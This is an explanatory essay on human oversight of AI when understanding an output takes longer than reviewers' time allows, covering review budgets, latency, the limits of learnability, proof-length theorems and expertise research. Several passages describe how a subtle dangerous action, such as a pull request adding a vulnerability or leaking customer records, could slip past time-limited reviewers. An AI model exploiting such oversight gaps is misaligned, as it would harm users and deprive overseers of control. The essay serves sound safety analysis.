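# Human oversight of AI when understanding takes longer than the time available

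## How does understanding something eventually differ from understanding it in time?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people checking what AI systems produce, whether by rating a model's answers during training, auditing a system before release, or approving an agent's actions during a task. This takes time because the person has to examine the output and may first have to learn the ideas it depends on. For example, a race condition is a fault that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order. Someone who has never learned the concept cannot tell whether a program is free of such faults, however carefully they read it, but they probably could after a free week with a textbook.

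An AI output is *comprehensible in principle* if a person could understand it given unlimited time and good teaching. It is *comprehensible within budget* if the person who has to judge it can understand it in the time they have. The *judge* is the person, or a model standing in for one, who decides whether an AI output or argument is correct. The *oversight budget* is the human time and attention available for judging AI work, either in total or per item. The *comprehension cost* of something is the time a given person needs to understand it well enough to judge it, including the time to learn whatever it presupposes. This time varies a great deal between people. For example, a database engineer would need much less time than a biologist to understand the same change to a database.

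*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods of judging an AI system's work reliably even when the system knows more, or works faster, than the people judging it. Researchers have not always given ability and speed equal weight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focused on ability, presenting the problem as one of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also considers efficiency. In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the problem begins where behaviour goes beyond people's ability to "efficiently judge" it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, "especially at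 machine scale and speed". They therefore plan to use AI systems for much of the oversight. People remain part of the process because human judgement still underlies the methods that developers use to train and check their models, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

Many proposals try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones that a person can make reliably. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says this lowers the judge's mental burden because each debater exposes the other's errors. In *decomposition*, people or AI systems break a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it, so no single judge has to understand the whole problem.

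### Many actions, and a small budget for each

In a 2024 AI Alignment Forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that cost is the more important half of the problem. He noted that people who write about scalable oversight tend to describe one situation, in which an extremely powerful AI takes an action with subtle properties that humans cannot understand, and the humans need to know whether it is safe. He agreed that scalable oversight should help in that situation.

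Shlegeris focuses instead on the case where AI systems take many actions, and people would eventually understand any one of them if they spent a very long time investigating it, but don't have that much time for each. Scalable oversight should then let people judge actions in far fewer hours. He put this in terms of a Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between the quality of judgements and the human time spent on them. An overseer on the frontier can get better judgements only by spending more time. A better oversight method moves the frontier outwards, so that the same hours produce better judgements.

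Researchers can measure how much human review an AI system needs to reach a given level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. The first system needed about a third more review, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not reveal.

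Shlegeris gave two reasons for expecting time per action to be the binding limit. First, developers will probably need to oversee many actions, so they must settle on an amount of human labour for each, and that amount determines how subtle a dangerous action must be to escape notice. It is unlikely to be anywhere near the labour available to the whole project. Second, he thinks that a lot of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models, the first ones powerful enough to change the world substantially, and that these will not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that an entire AI project would fail to assess even if it devoted all its resources to that action, but very plausible that the action would get past a reviewer with a realistic amount of time.

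Shlegeris concedes that the argument has a limit, because some actions are so subtle that assessing just one would exceed the project's whole budget. In practice, such an assessment might as well be impossible. How much this limit matters depends on how capable the models become. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and if they are right, the share of actions that exceed the budget should grow over time. The quantitative view applies until that happens, and afterwards it still applies to the easier part of the work.

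In software, reviewers may already have less time to understand each line of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its code base as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites another Anthropic figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa warns that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But a reviewer's workload depends on the amount of code, and if total review hours had stayed constant, each line would now get an eighth as much attention as before.

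*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the results. Still, the respondents' doubts were about changes to ordinary software, which they could presumably understand given enough time.

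### What the judge has to find out

How much time a judge needs depends on what "understand" means, a question that a reader of Shlegeris's post raised. If a maze-solving AI turns left, it is hard to see what a person could understand about the turn apart from the plan for the whole maze. A reply in the comments gave a more practical case, in which an AI is told to add a feature to a code base or fix a bug. The AI writes the code, runs tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits damage) and submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A reviewer must rate the change and determine whether it is actively harmful, for example because it adds a security vulnerability. To do so, the reviewer needs to understand some parts of the code base, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, and can also read the record of everything the AI did.

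The reader then tried to restate the claim as saying that people could eventually understand each subproblem and its solution. According to the reply, this wording was too strong, because people only need to know how good the proposed answer to a subproblem is, not which answer is best. A judge may therefore need to know which answer is best, how good the proposed answer is, or whether it is actively harmful, and these can take very different amounts of effort to understand.

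If an AI speeds up a slow search page by storing recent results and showing them again, a reviewer can learn how good the change is by timing the page before and after and running the existing tests. To learn whether it is the best change, the reviewer would have to compare it with other designs, such as reorganising the database, and would need enough expertise to think of them. Ruling out harm is a separate task, because the stored results might include one customer's private records, which the page would then show to the next customer. Timing the page would not reveal this, and no other test would unless someone had thought of the danger and written the test to check for it.

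Reviewers can usually save a great deal of time by not looking for the best answer, but they seldom can skip checking for harm. A single flaw anywhere can make a change harmful, so a reviewer who wants to rule out harm must, in the worst case, understand the whole change. UK AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading code whether or how it will run, and expects that human auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code they review. It also worries about auditors' attention, since nearly everything they see will be fine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose the particular fault.

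Sometimes the judge can ignore the individual steps and review the whole run as a single "action". The reply in the comments suggested that for the maze, it is probably fine to look only at where the AI ends up, how fast it gets there and what resources it uses. Nobody cares about particular turns, and harmful side effects are very unlikely unless the AI is far beyond human intelligence. A pull request is only partly like the maze, because tests can show where the AI ended up, but the side effects matter.

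### A budget for learning and reviewing

A judge has to review every action, so the time spent on review grows with the number of actions. Learning a concept takes time only once, and the judge can then use it on every later action that involves it.

Let B be the oversight budget for some period, in minutes. Suppose that the AI's actions in that period rely on K concepts that the judges do not yet know, and that concept number k takes L<sub>k</sub> minutes to learn. There are N actions, and a judge who already knows the relevant concepts needs r<sub>i</sub> minutes to review action number i. The judges can keep up only if

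**(L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>K</sub>) + (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>N</sub>) ≤ B**

An invented example gives a feeling for the sizes. Five reviewers with 30 hours each have 150 hours a week, or 9,000 minutes. They share 10,000 AI actions a week, so each action gets 0.9 minutes, which is 54 seconds. Now some of the actions start to use a concept that takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to learn. What the concept costs per action depends on how many actions use it:

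| Actions that use the concept | Learning time per action | Compared with an ordinary 0.9-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 minutes | about 1,330 times as much |
| 100 | 12 minutes | about 13 times as much |
| 2,000 | 0.6 minutes | two-thirds as much |
| 10,000 | 0.12 minutes | about an eighth as much |

At 2,000 actions, there appears to be enough time to learn the concept, but learning it still cuts into the time for review. Suppose one reviewer learns it and takes all 2,000 actions. Learning takes 20 of that person's 30 hours, and the remaining ten allow 0.3 minutes for each review. In the following weeks the reviewer has the full 0.9 minutes again, provided that the AI keeps using the same concept. If the work cannot all go to one person and every reviewer has to learn the concept, learning takes 100 of the team's 150 hours. The inequality must then count L<sub>k</sub> once for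 each judge who learns it.

Learning several new concepts at once soon uses up the team's time. Seven concepts of this size, each learned by one reviewer, take 8,400 of the 9,000 minutes and leave 3.6 seconds per action. Learning an eighth would push the total past 9,000 minutes before anyone reviewed an action, although all eight may be comprehensible in principle. An AI that keeps returning to a few new ideas therefore takes much less time to oversee than one that invents a new idea for every task, even if each idea is equally hard.

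The inequality is simplified in that it assumes learning takes a fixed amount of time, whereas people improve gradually with practice, along a learning curve, and learning one concept may make the next easier. It also assumes a fixed quality of review, although a judge can always shorten r<sub>i</sub> by looking less carefully, which is the easiest way to satisfy the inequality and probably the most common.

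*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, takes a more honest approach. It recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, and would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keep people for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. This lowers N but does less to reduce the time needed for learning, because the novel actions left to reviewers are the most likely to require new concepts.

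A judge can also divide time unevenly. UK AISI points to decision-making research suggesting that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly, because the easy ones need no more thought and more thought would not help enough with the hard ones. The lone action that requires 20 hours of study looks like one of these very hard choices. A sensible judge might reject it at once, or ask the AI for a version that doesn't use the concept, and accept losing whatever value the original had.

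For training, the size of N depends on how many labels very powerful models will need to learn from, a technical question that Shlegeris considers extremely important and neglected. He uses "label" for whatever the oversight process feeds into training, such as a preference between two proposed actions, or a reward that the model adjusts its behaviour in response to during reinforcement learning. If very powerful models need fewer labels than current ones, developers may do best to collect far fewer and put much more effort into each. In the invented example, 100 labels a week would allow 90 minutes for each. A commenter on the post pointed to an experiment in which larger models did learn from less data, though in a setting with several interacting agents. He also asked for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources put into it, for instance in auditing code for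 backdoors. However, needing fewer labels would not help with overseeing actions in deployment, where any single action might be catastrophic.

### Throughput and latency

An oversight process can fail by producing too few judgements or by producing them too late. Shlegeris calls the first a problem of *throughput*, meaning that the budget cannot buy enough labels of a given quality. The second is a problem of *latency*. Slow reviews make AI agents substantially less efficient when they must wait for a person to approve a potentially catastrophic action. Late labels also make online training, in which the model learns from its own recent behaviour, less effective.

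The time it takes to understand a concept affects both how much work reviewers can get through and how long each action waits, but hiring helps more with the first. A company that doubles its team of reviewers roughly doubles its throughput. The first action that depends on the 20-hour concept still has to wait 20 hours, which is two-thirds of a reviewer's week in the invented example. Extra staff don't shorten that wait, because five people can't each learn a fifth of the concept and combine the parts into one person's understanding. They might be able to divide the question so that none of them needs the whole concept, which is the hope behind decomposition. Otherwise the organisation has to teach its reviewers before the work arrives, and it can do that only for concepts it anticipates.

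Latency also gives an agent's owner a reason to approve an action without understanding it, because an agent that can finish its task in minutes but sits idle for most of a week costs the owner money. The inequality does not capture this because it only adds up hours over a period. A team may have enough hours in total and still be too slow for an important decision.

### Time and expertise

Shortage of time is one of several limits on human supervision. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at UK AISI and their collaborators, lists five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement; plural and contested values, which can divide judges who understand the work equally well; limited counterfactual reasoning, or difficulty working out what would have happened had things been otherwise; limited attention and throughput;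 and "expertise-limited verification", or difficulty checking work beyond one's own knowledge. The last two concern the time and effort needed to understand the work.

Time and expertise are linked because gaining expertise takes time. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes scalable oversight as amplifying a human signal that is "weak or sparse". The signal can be read as weak when judges know too little to judge well, and as sparse when they have too little time to judge much. If a team spends its week studying, its judgments improve but it has time to make fewer of them.

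More time may not always make a reviewer's judgement more accurate, though. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say they think AI safety research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If the flaw lies in how people judge, a reviewer with a free month may reach the same wrong verdict with more confidence. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks and found that substantially longer completion times did not consistently bring higher accuracy. This is only weak evidence about time itself, because the study compared groups of raters who had different kinds of AI assistance, or none, and the records do not establish that the researchers assigned raters to these groups at random.

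An organisation can test whether its overseers miss faults because they lack time or for some other reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing overseers on constructed cases, where the correct outcome is known in advance, and on past cases that people have assessed with sufficient time and resources, then comparing those verdicts with what overseers catch under their real workload. The constructed cases are more informative for this purpose if the organisation gives them to some reviewers under normal workload and to others with no time limit. If only the reviewers with no time limit find a planted fault, the others needed more time. If those reviewers miss it too, more time for the same kind of review will not help, and the cause is their training, their judgement or the difficulty of the case itself.

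## Could people learn any concept an AI produces, given unlimited time?

A larger oversight budget helps only if the judges can learn the concepts they are missing. In the earlier examples they always could, because every new concept took 20 hours to learn. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are ideas that people could never learn, however long they studied.

### Universal explainers and universal computers

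David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In the reply, quoted at length in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if Rees means brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If Rees means a difference in kind that no machine could make up, he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

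The first half of this reply relies on universal computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed list of rules. He showed that a single machine of this kind can carry out any computation that any other can, a property called universality. Turing had modelled the machine on a person working with pencil and paper, so a patient person with enough paper can also do anything a computer can. An AI system is a program running on a computer, so a person could in principle work through by hand whatever it does when it uses a concept.

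In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) make a stronger claim, about minds rather than paper. They argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people never learn fundamentally new concepts. On Fodor's account, people learn by forming and testing hypotheses. To test a hypothesis about what a carburettor is, a learner must already be able to express it, and so must already have the concept. He concluded that nearly all concepts with a word of their own are innate, including CARBURETTOR, a view called radical concept nativism. If Fodor were right, whether people could acquire an AI's concept would depend on which concepts they were born with.

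Rule and Piantadosi reply that learners build concepts out of simpler parts. In one model of how children learn words, CAUSE, GO and UP combine to make LIFT, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up. The smallest parts may not be concepts, just as the bits that make up a computer file are not files. A universal system needs very few parts. Combinatory logic has only two, and their combinations can express every computation. If the mind is a computation, then concepts are computations too, and a mind with universal building blocks can express all of them. Rule and Piantadosi therefore think that, in theory, people have no expressive power left to gain.

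This account suits AI concepts particularly well because any concept that an AI uses must exist in the AI as a computation, whereas one can doubt that the human concept of justice is a computation. People have already learned a few AI concepts. For example, researchers taught chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero.

### Minds with permanent blind spots

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms, but it might notice the events that atoms explain and remain permanently puzzled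 by them.

McGinn treats cognitive closure as a fact about the mind that implies nothing strange about the world. Electrons are real and obey ordinary natural laws, even though monkeys cannot understand them. This answers the second half of Deutsch's argument, because something can have an explanation that people cannot grasp.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) similarly separates *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He bases the distinction on biology. The genetic endowment that lets people grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects it to both enable and limit mental capacities in the same way. Rats cannot learn to solve a maze that depends on prime numbers, no matter how much training they get, because they lack the concept. Chomsky considers it a truism, for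 anyone who accepts modern biology, that people have such limits too, and he cites Deutsch's book as an example of the contrary opinion.

Deutsch can accept this whole argument about rats. He believes that humans made a jump to universality, and if rats never made it, their failures tell us little about ours. A fixed endowment also doesn't by itself imply a limited range of concepts. A laptop's fixed design stops it from doing many things, but given enough memory it can run any program. Chomsky's premise establishes that human minds have some limits, but not that any of them restricts which concepts people can learn.

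The historical record doesn't settle the question either. McGinn notes that John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and now appears to have been wrong. McGinn also suggests that people trying to explain consciousness could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds do learn relativity when they are older. The one problem he proposes as permanently beyond human understanding is how the brain gives rise to consciousness, and he calls the long failure to solve it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He makes a good case that permanent limits are possible, but neither he nor Chomsky identifies a concept that an AI might use and people could never learn.

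### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

The argument from pencil and paper also has a problem, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is the standard example. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in the rules and passes back the symbols they prescribe, and the people outside take his replies for those of a fluent speaker. He has executed the whole program by hand without understanding any Chinese.

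Searle meant his Chinese room story to show that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, a claim that remains controversial. Some critics say that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Others object that the story encourages people to imagine a very crude program, such as a giant table of replies to every possible conversation. No such table would fit in the observable universe, and a program small enough to exist would need something like abstract concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, finds this response extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

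Both sides of the dispute agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. For oversight, that matters more than whether the room does, because the man would have to judge whether an answer was true. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the room this way to argue against plans to build up understanding from many small human steps. A commenter in the Deutsch discussion applied the same reasoning to Einstein's remark, which Deutsch quotes, that "My pencil and I are more clever than I". The commenter suggested that the pencil helped because Einstein took the important results back into his own head and could reason further with them. Someone who worked through an AI's calculations line by line might take back only the final number.

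Rule and Piantadosi anticipate part of this objection. They use "universality" to mean more than an ability to follow rules mechanically, since they believe that people can devise, execute and analyse virtually any computation. Their evidence is that people master universal systems, including ordinary programming languages, and can reason about how these behave. This is good evidence that people can understand the systems, but weaker evidence that they can understand everything written in them, because a programmer who knows Python thoroughly can still be baffled by a particular Python program.

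Deutsch's argument also depends on more than computation, because he treats the ability to explain as a further kind of universality. He only "tentatively" assumes that people acquired this ability together with attributes such as consciousness. It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that people could eventually learn any concept, and a good deal of human history supports it, but no one has proved it.

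### Possible in principle and possible in time

Even if the hypothesis is true, an overseer would not know whether a given concept takes an afternoon or a thousand years to learn. The pencil-and-paper argument gives some idea of how long "eventually" can be. A small language model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 600 years. Computers do the arithmetic faster, but this doesn't speed up the person's learning.

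Deutsch deliberately leaves time limits out of his argument. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he recalls his childhood hope of knowing everything that was known, by which he meant understanding rather than memorising it. He would not have been disappointed to hear that more publications appear each day than anyone could read in a lifetime. Ignoring time makes sense when asking how far human understanding can reach, but not when asking what a reviewer can understand in the 54 seconds available for each action.

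Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks philosophers have generally paid too little attention to time. Computability theory studies whether a computer could ever solve a problem, while complexity theory studies how the time, memory and other resources needed grow as the problem gets larger. Philosophers have absorbed much of computability theory but little of complexity theory. Yet Aaronson notes that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so what matters is which ones anyone can solve efficiently.

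His example comes from a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always find out by trying every string of that length, which takes about 2<sup>n</sup> attempts if each symbol is a 0 or a 1. The question is therefore decidable, but for n = 1,000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before this search ended.

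Aaronson applies the same idea to knowledge. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but far fewer can say what the prime factors of 1,591 are, although the two answers contain the same information. He suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers questions of a certain kind "in a reasonable amount of time". By this standard, a reviewer who would need ten years to work out whether a program is safe does not know whether it is safe.

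However, an overseer cannot use complexity theory to predict how long learning will take. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n<sup>2</sup>, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2<sup>n</sup> does. They ignore smaller differences, partly because those depend on the details of the machine. But the difference between two minutes and 20 hours is decisive for a reviewer. Complexity theory also describes how time grows with the size of a problem, and there is no agreed way to measure the size of a concept.

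### Short proofs and enormous ones

Gödel had already found an extreme case of the gap between eventually and soon. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also reason about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on, and each system proves everything that the one below it can. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, writes Z<sub>0</sub> for Peano arithmetic, Z<sub>1</sub> for second-order arithmetic and Z<sub>i</sub> for the system of order i + 1. The speed-up theorem, which Gödel stated in 1936, is then:

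**For every i, no computable function bounds the number of steps in the shortest Z<sub>i</sub> proof of a statement in terms of the number of steps in its Z<sub>i+1</sub> proof.**

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement that both systems can prove has a proof of k steps in the stronger system but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in the weaker one. In an even stronger version of this result, there is an infinite list of statements that both systems can prove, and a fixed number k such that each statement has a proof of at most k steps in the stronger system. In the weaker system, no fixed number of steps is enough for every statement on the list.

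Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on lengths of proofs. Other logicians proved it for length measured in symbols, and for length measured in steps in certain restricted languages. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

An example based on proof length shows how such a gap arises. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. Using Gödel's methods, a logician can construct a statement that amounts to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement shorter than a googolplex symbols". If there were a shorter proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute the statement. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and the statement is true.

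This argument takes a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which can't be proved within Peano arithmetic. A mathematician limited to Peano arithmetic could still prove the statement in principle, by checking that no string shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but this valid proof would be too long for anyone to write down.

For oversight, the theorem is a warning by analogy. A judge may already have everything needed to reach the right conclusion eventually, but that sets no useful limit on how long it will take. An argument that fits on a page in the AI's own terms might be far too long for the judge to get through when restated in terms the judge knows.

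But the theorem is about formal proofs, and it does not show that any concept takes people a long time to learn. People are not confined to one formal system. Anyone who followed the argument about the googolplex has used the stronger assumption, and doing so took perhaps a few minutes. The example therefore also shows how much work a new idea can save. The statement was also designed to be hard to prove. Logicians have found more natural statements whose shortest proofs are enormous, but the theorem gives no reason to think that an AI's work will often involve them.

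The speed-up comes from new axioms that let the stronger system prove more, whereas many new concepts only abbreviate things that people could already say. "Race condition", for instance, is a short name for a situation that a programmer could describe at length. Replacing abbreviations with their full definitions makes an argument longer by an amount we can calculate in advance, so Gödel's theorem does not apply, but that amount can be very large. If each of 30 definitions uses the previous one twice, the last expands into more than a billion copies of the original idea. A judge who won't learn the definitions may have no practical way to follow the argument.

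When an AI really does propose a new axiom, the judge also has to decide whether to believe it. The short proof about the googolplex convinces only someone who accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A judge may learn what an assumption means in minutes but may need much longer to find out whether it is safe to rely on, so a short argument with an unfamiliar premise can still take a long time to review.

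### Limited memory and the concepts people learn

Fodor admitted that limits on memory and time affect which concepts a mind can express, but thought them theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi call this a mistake, because actual learners always have such limits. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It cannot express a thought that needs six, even though its building blocks are universal. Now suppose it groups three of the symbols into one *chunk*, a familiar pattern it can hold in memory as a single item, and the other three into a second. The thought now needs only two symbols. The mind has learned a concept it could not previously express, although its theoretical power has not changed.

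On this view, much of intellectual development consists of making useful concepts easier to reach. Rule and Piantadosi describe a learner's degree of possession of a concept c as T(c) − R(c). T(c) is the total information needed to specify c, in bits, and R(c) is the information the learner still has to take in from outside before being able to represent c.

They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. A program with an ordinary keyboard can produce the book, but the typist has to supply nearly all of those bits. A second program adds 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user only has to press them in the right order, and there are 19! possible orders, so choosing the right one takes log<sub>2</sub> 19!, or about 57 bits. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts, but the user of the first has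 to supply about ten thousand times as much information to produce *The Hobbit*.

The same measure can express the disagreement between McGinn and Deutsch. If a mind is cognitively closed to a concept, R(c) is infinite, because no amount of information would be enough. If people are universal in Rule and Piantadosi's sense, R(c) is finite for every concept, though it may be enormous and may even exceed T(c). Rule and Piantadosi suggest relativity as a possible case, since thinking habitually in terms of Newtonian space and time could make the theory harder to learn than its content alone would. If AI systems form concepts that clash with human habits, an overseer could infer little from a concept's short description in code about how long it takes to learn.

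Nobody has measured R(c) for a concept that an overseer might need, so the proposal is still more a definition than a finding. R(c) is also measured in bits rather than hours. If a person can absorb at most b useful bits an hour, learning takes at least R(c)/b hours, but it may take much longer because people often need to see the same information many times before they absorb it. Someone planning a review needs to know the maximum learning time, and the formula gives only the minimum.

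### What an overseer needs to know instead

Let L(c) be the time that a particular person needs to learn concept c with good teaching. The hypothesis that people can learn anything and the assumption that an overseer needs differ in the order of two phrases:

- **Learnable eventually:** for every concept c, there is some time t such that L(c) ≤ t.
- **Learnable within a bound:** there is some time t such that, for every concept c that matters, L(c) ≤ t.

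In the first statement, t can differ for each concept and grow without limit, while in the second, one value of t has to cover every concept. The first does not imply the second. Similarly, every statement in Gödel's infinite list has a proof in the weaker system, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. The second statement could be true with a bound of 70 years, which would be too long to help anyone, so to be useful t must also fit within the oversight budget.

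The bound only has to cover a concept the AI uses if the judge would probably reach the wrong verdict without it. The number of new concepts in a given period also needs a limit, since eight concepts at 20 hours each were too many for the team in the earlier example.

The overseer also needs to know the bound on learning time in advance. A reviewer who has studied for 30 hours without success cannot tell whether understanding is an hour away, a year away or impossible. Gödel wrote in his letter that, if a fast enough proof-finding machine existed, a mathematician could choose a length n so large that, when the machine found no proof of that length, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. With a reliable bound on learning time, an organisation would likewise know when to stop studying an output and reject it. Setting that bound requires data on how long people take to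 learn hard concepts.

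## How long does it take a person to learn a hard concept?

Reading is usually a small part of the time it takes to understand something. An adult typically reads ordinary English at about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer with 54 seconds per action can read roughly 216 words. The reviewer may also have to learn unfamiliar ideas and their prerequisites, and must hold several ideas in mind at once to see how they fit together. Someone who has followed an explanation once often can't apply it reliably to a new case without practice. Psychologists have measured memory limits and the effects of practice for decades, and education researchers have more recently measured how much a learner's starting knowledge matters.

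### Why the same page takes a novice longer

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant this as a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four chunks.

How much a person can hold depends on what they already know, because the limit applies to chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of the digits 911 007 101 123. Someone who recognises the American emergency number and James Bond's code number has far less to remember than someone who sees twelve separate digits. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people had to remember words while researchers kept them from silently repeating the words. They recalled about three chunks, whether each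 chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned thoroughly beforehand, so learning the pairs roughly doubled the number of words they could recall.

Four items is only an average. People can repeat back about eight digits or six concrete words, partly because they can rehearse them, but they can hold in mind only one or two pictures of shaded cubes.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed how much chunks help an expert. A chess master, a strong club player and a beginner looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions,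 so the master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

The master had a store of familiar patterns. Chase and Simon timed the pauses as players put pieces on the board, and counted consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other as one chunk. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types, including chains of pawns that protect one another.

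The master also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3, which a fixed limit on chunks does not predict. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have grouped chunks together, or filled in part of the board from general knowledge of chess. They tested only one player at each level, but a larger study supports the link between chunks and skill. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who did not play. Among the rated players, the largest chunk a player recalled tended to be bigger for stronger players.

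Chase and Simon also let the players look again, for five seconds at a time, until they could rebuild the whole position. The master needed three or four looks, or 15 to 20 seconds. The beginner once needed 14 looks, or 70 seconds. A reviewer can look back at the page, but each look takes time, and one who takes in smaller chunks has to look back more often.

In software review, the difference can be much larger. Suppose two parts of a program each withdraw money from the same account. Each one reads the balance, checks that it is large enough, subtracts the amount and writes back the result. These eight steps can interleave in 70 different orders, and in some of them both withdrawals succeed although there is only enough money for one, a fault called a race condition. A novice has to trace the possible orders while keeping track of more steps than working memory can hold. An experienced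 programmer may need only a few seconds to see that nothing stops the balance from changing between the check and the write, because the fault is familiar.

The programmer's advantage depends on the code looking familiar. The chess master recalled 81% of the pieces in calmer positions from master games, but only 62% in a set where some positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Both sets came from real games, but the master complained that some positions in the second looked "unreasonable". If an AI system organises its code or proofs in ways that people don't, experienced reviewers could similarly lose part of their advantage, even when they know every concept involved.

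### Practice brings smaller and smaller gains

People build up chunks through practice, and they usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described this pattern as a power law, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* writes as:

**Y = aX<sup>−b</sup>**

Y is the error rate or the time a task takes, and X is the amount of practice. The constant a reflects how hard the skill is, and b reflects how fast the person learns it.

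Suppose a reviewer's first review of an unfamiliar kind of change takes 60 minutes and b is 0.32. Each doubling of practice then shortens the review by about a fifth. The second review takes 48 minutes, the eighth 31, the sixteenth 25 and the thirty-second 20. One more review after the first cuts the time by 12 minutes, but 16 more after the sixteenth cut it by only five.

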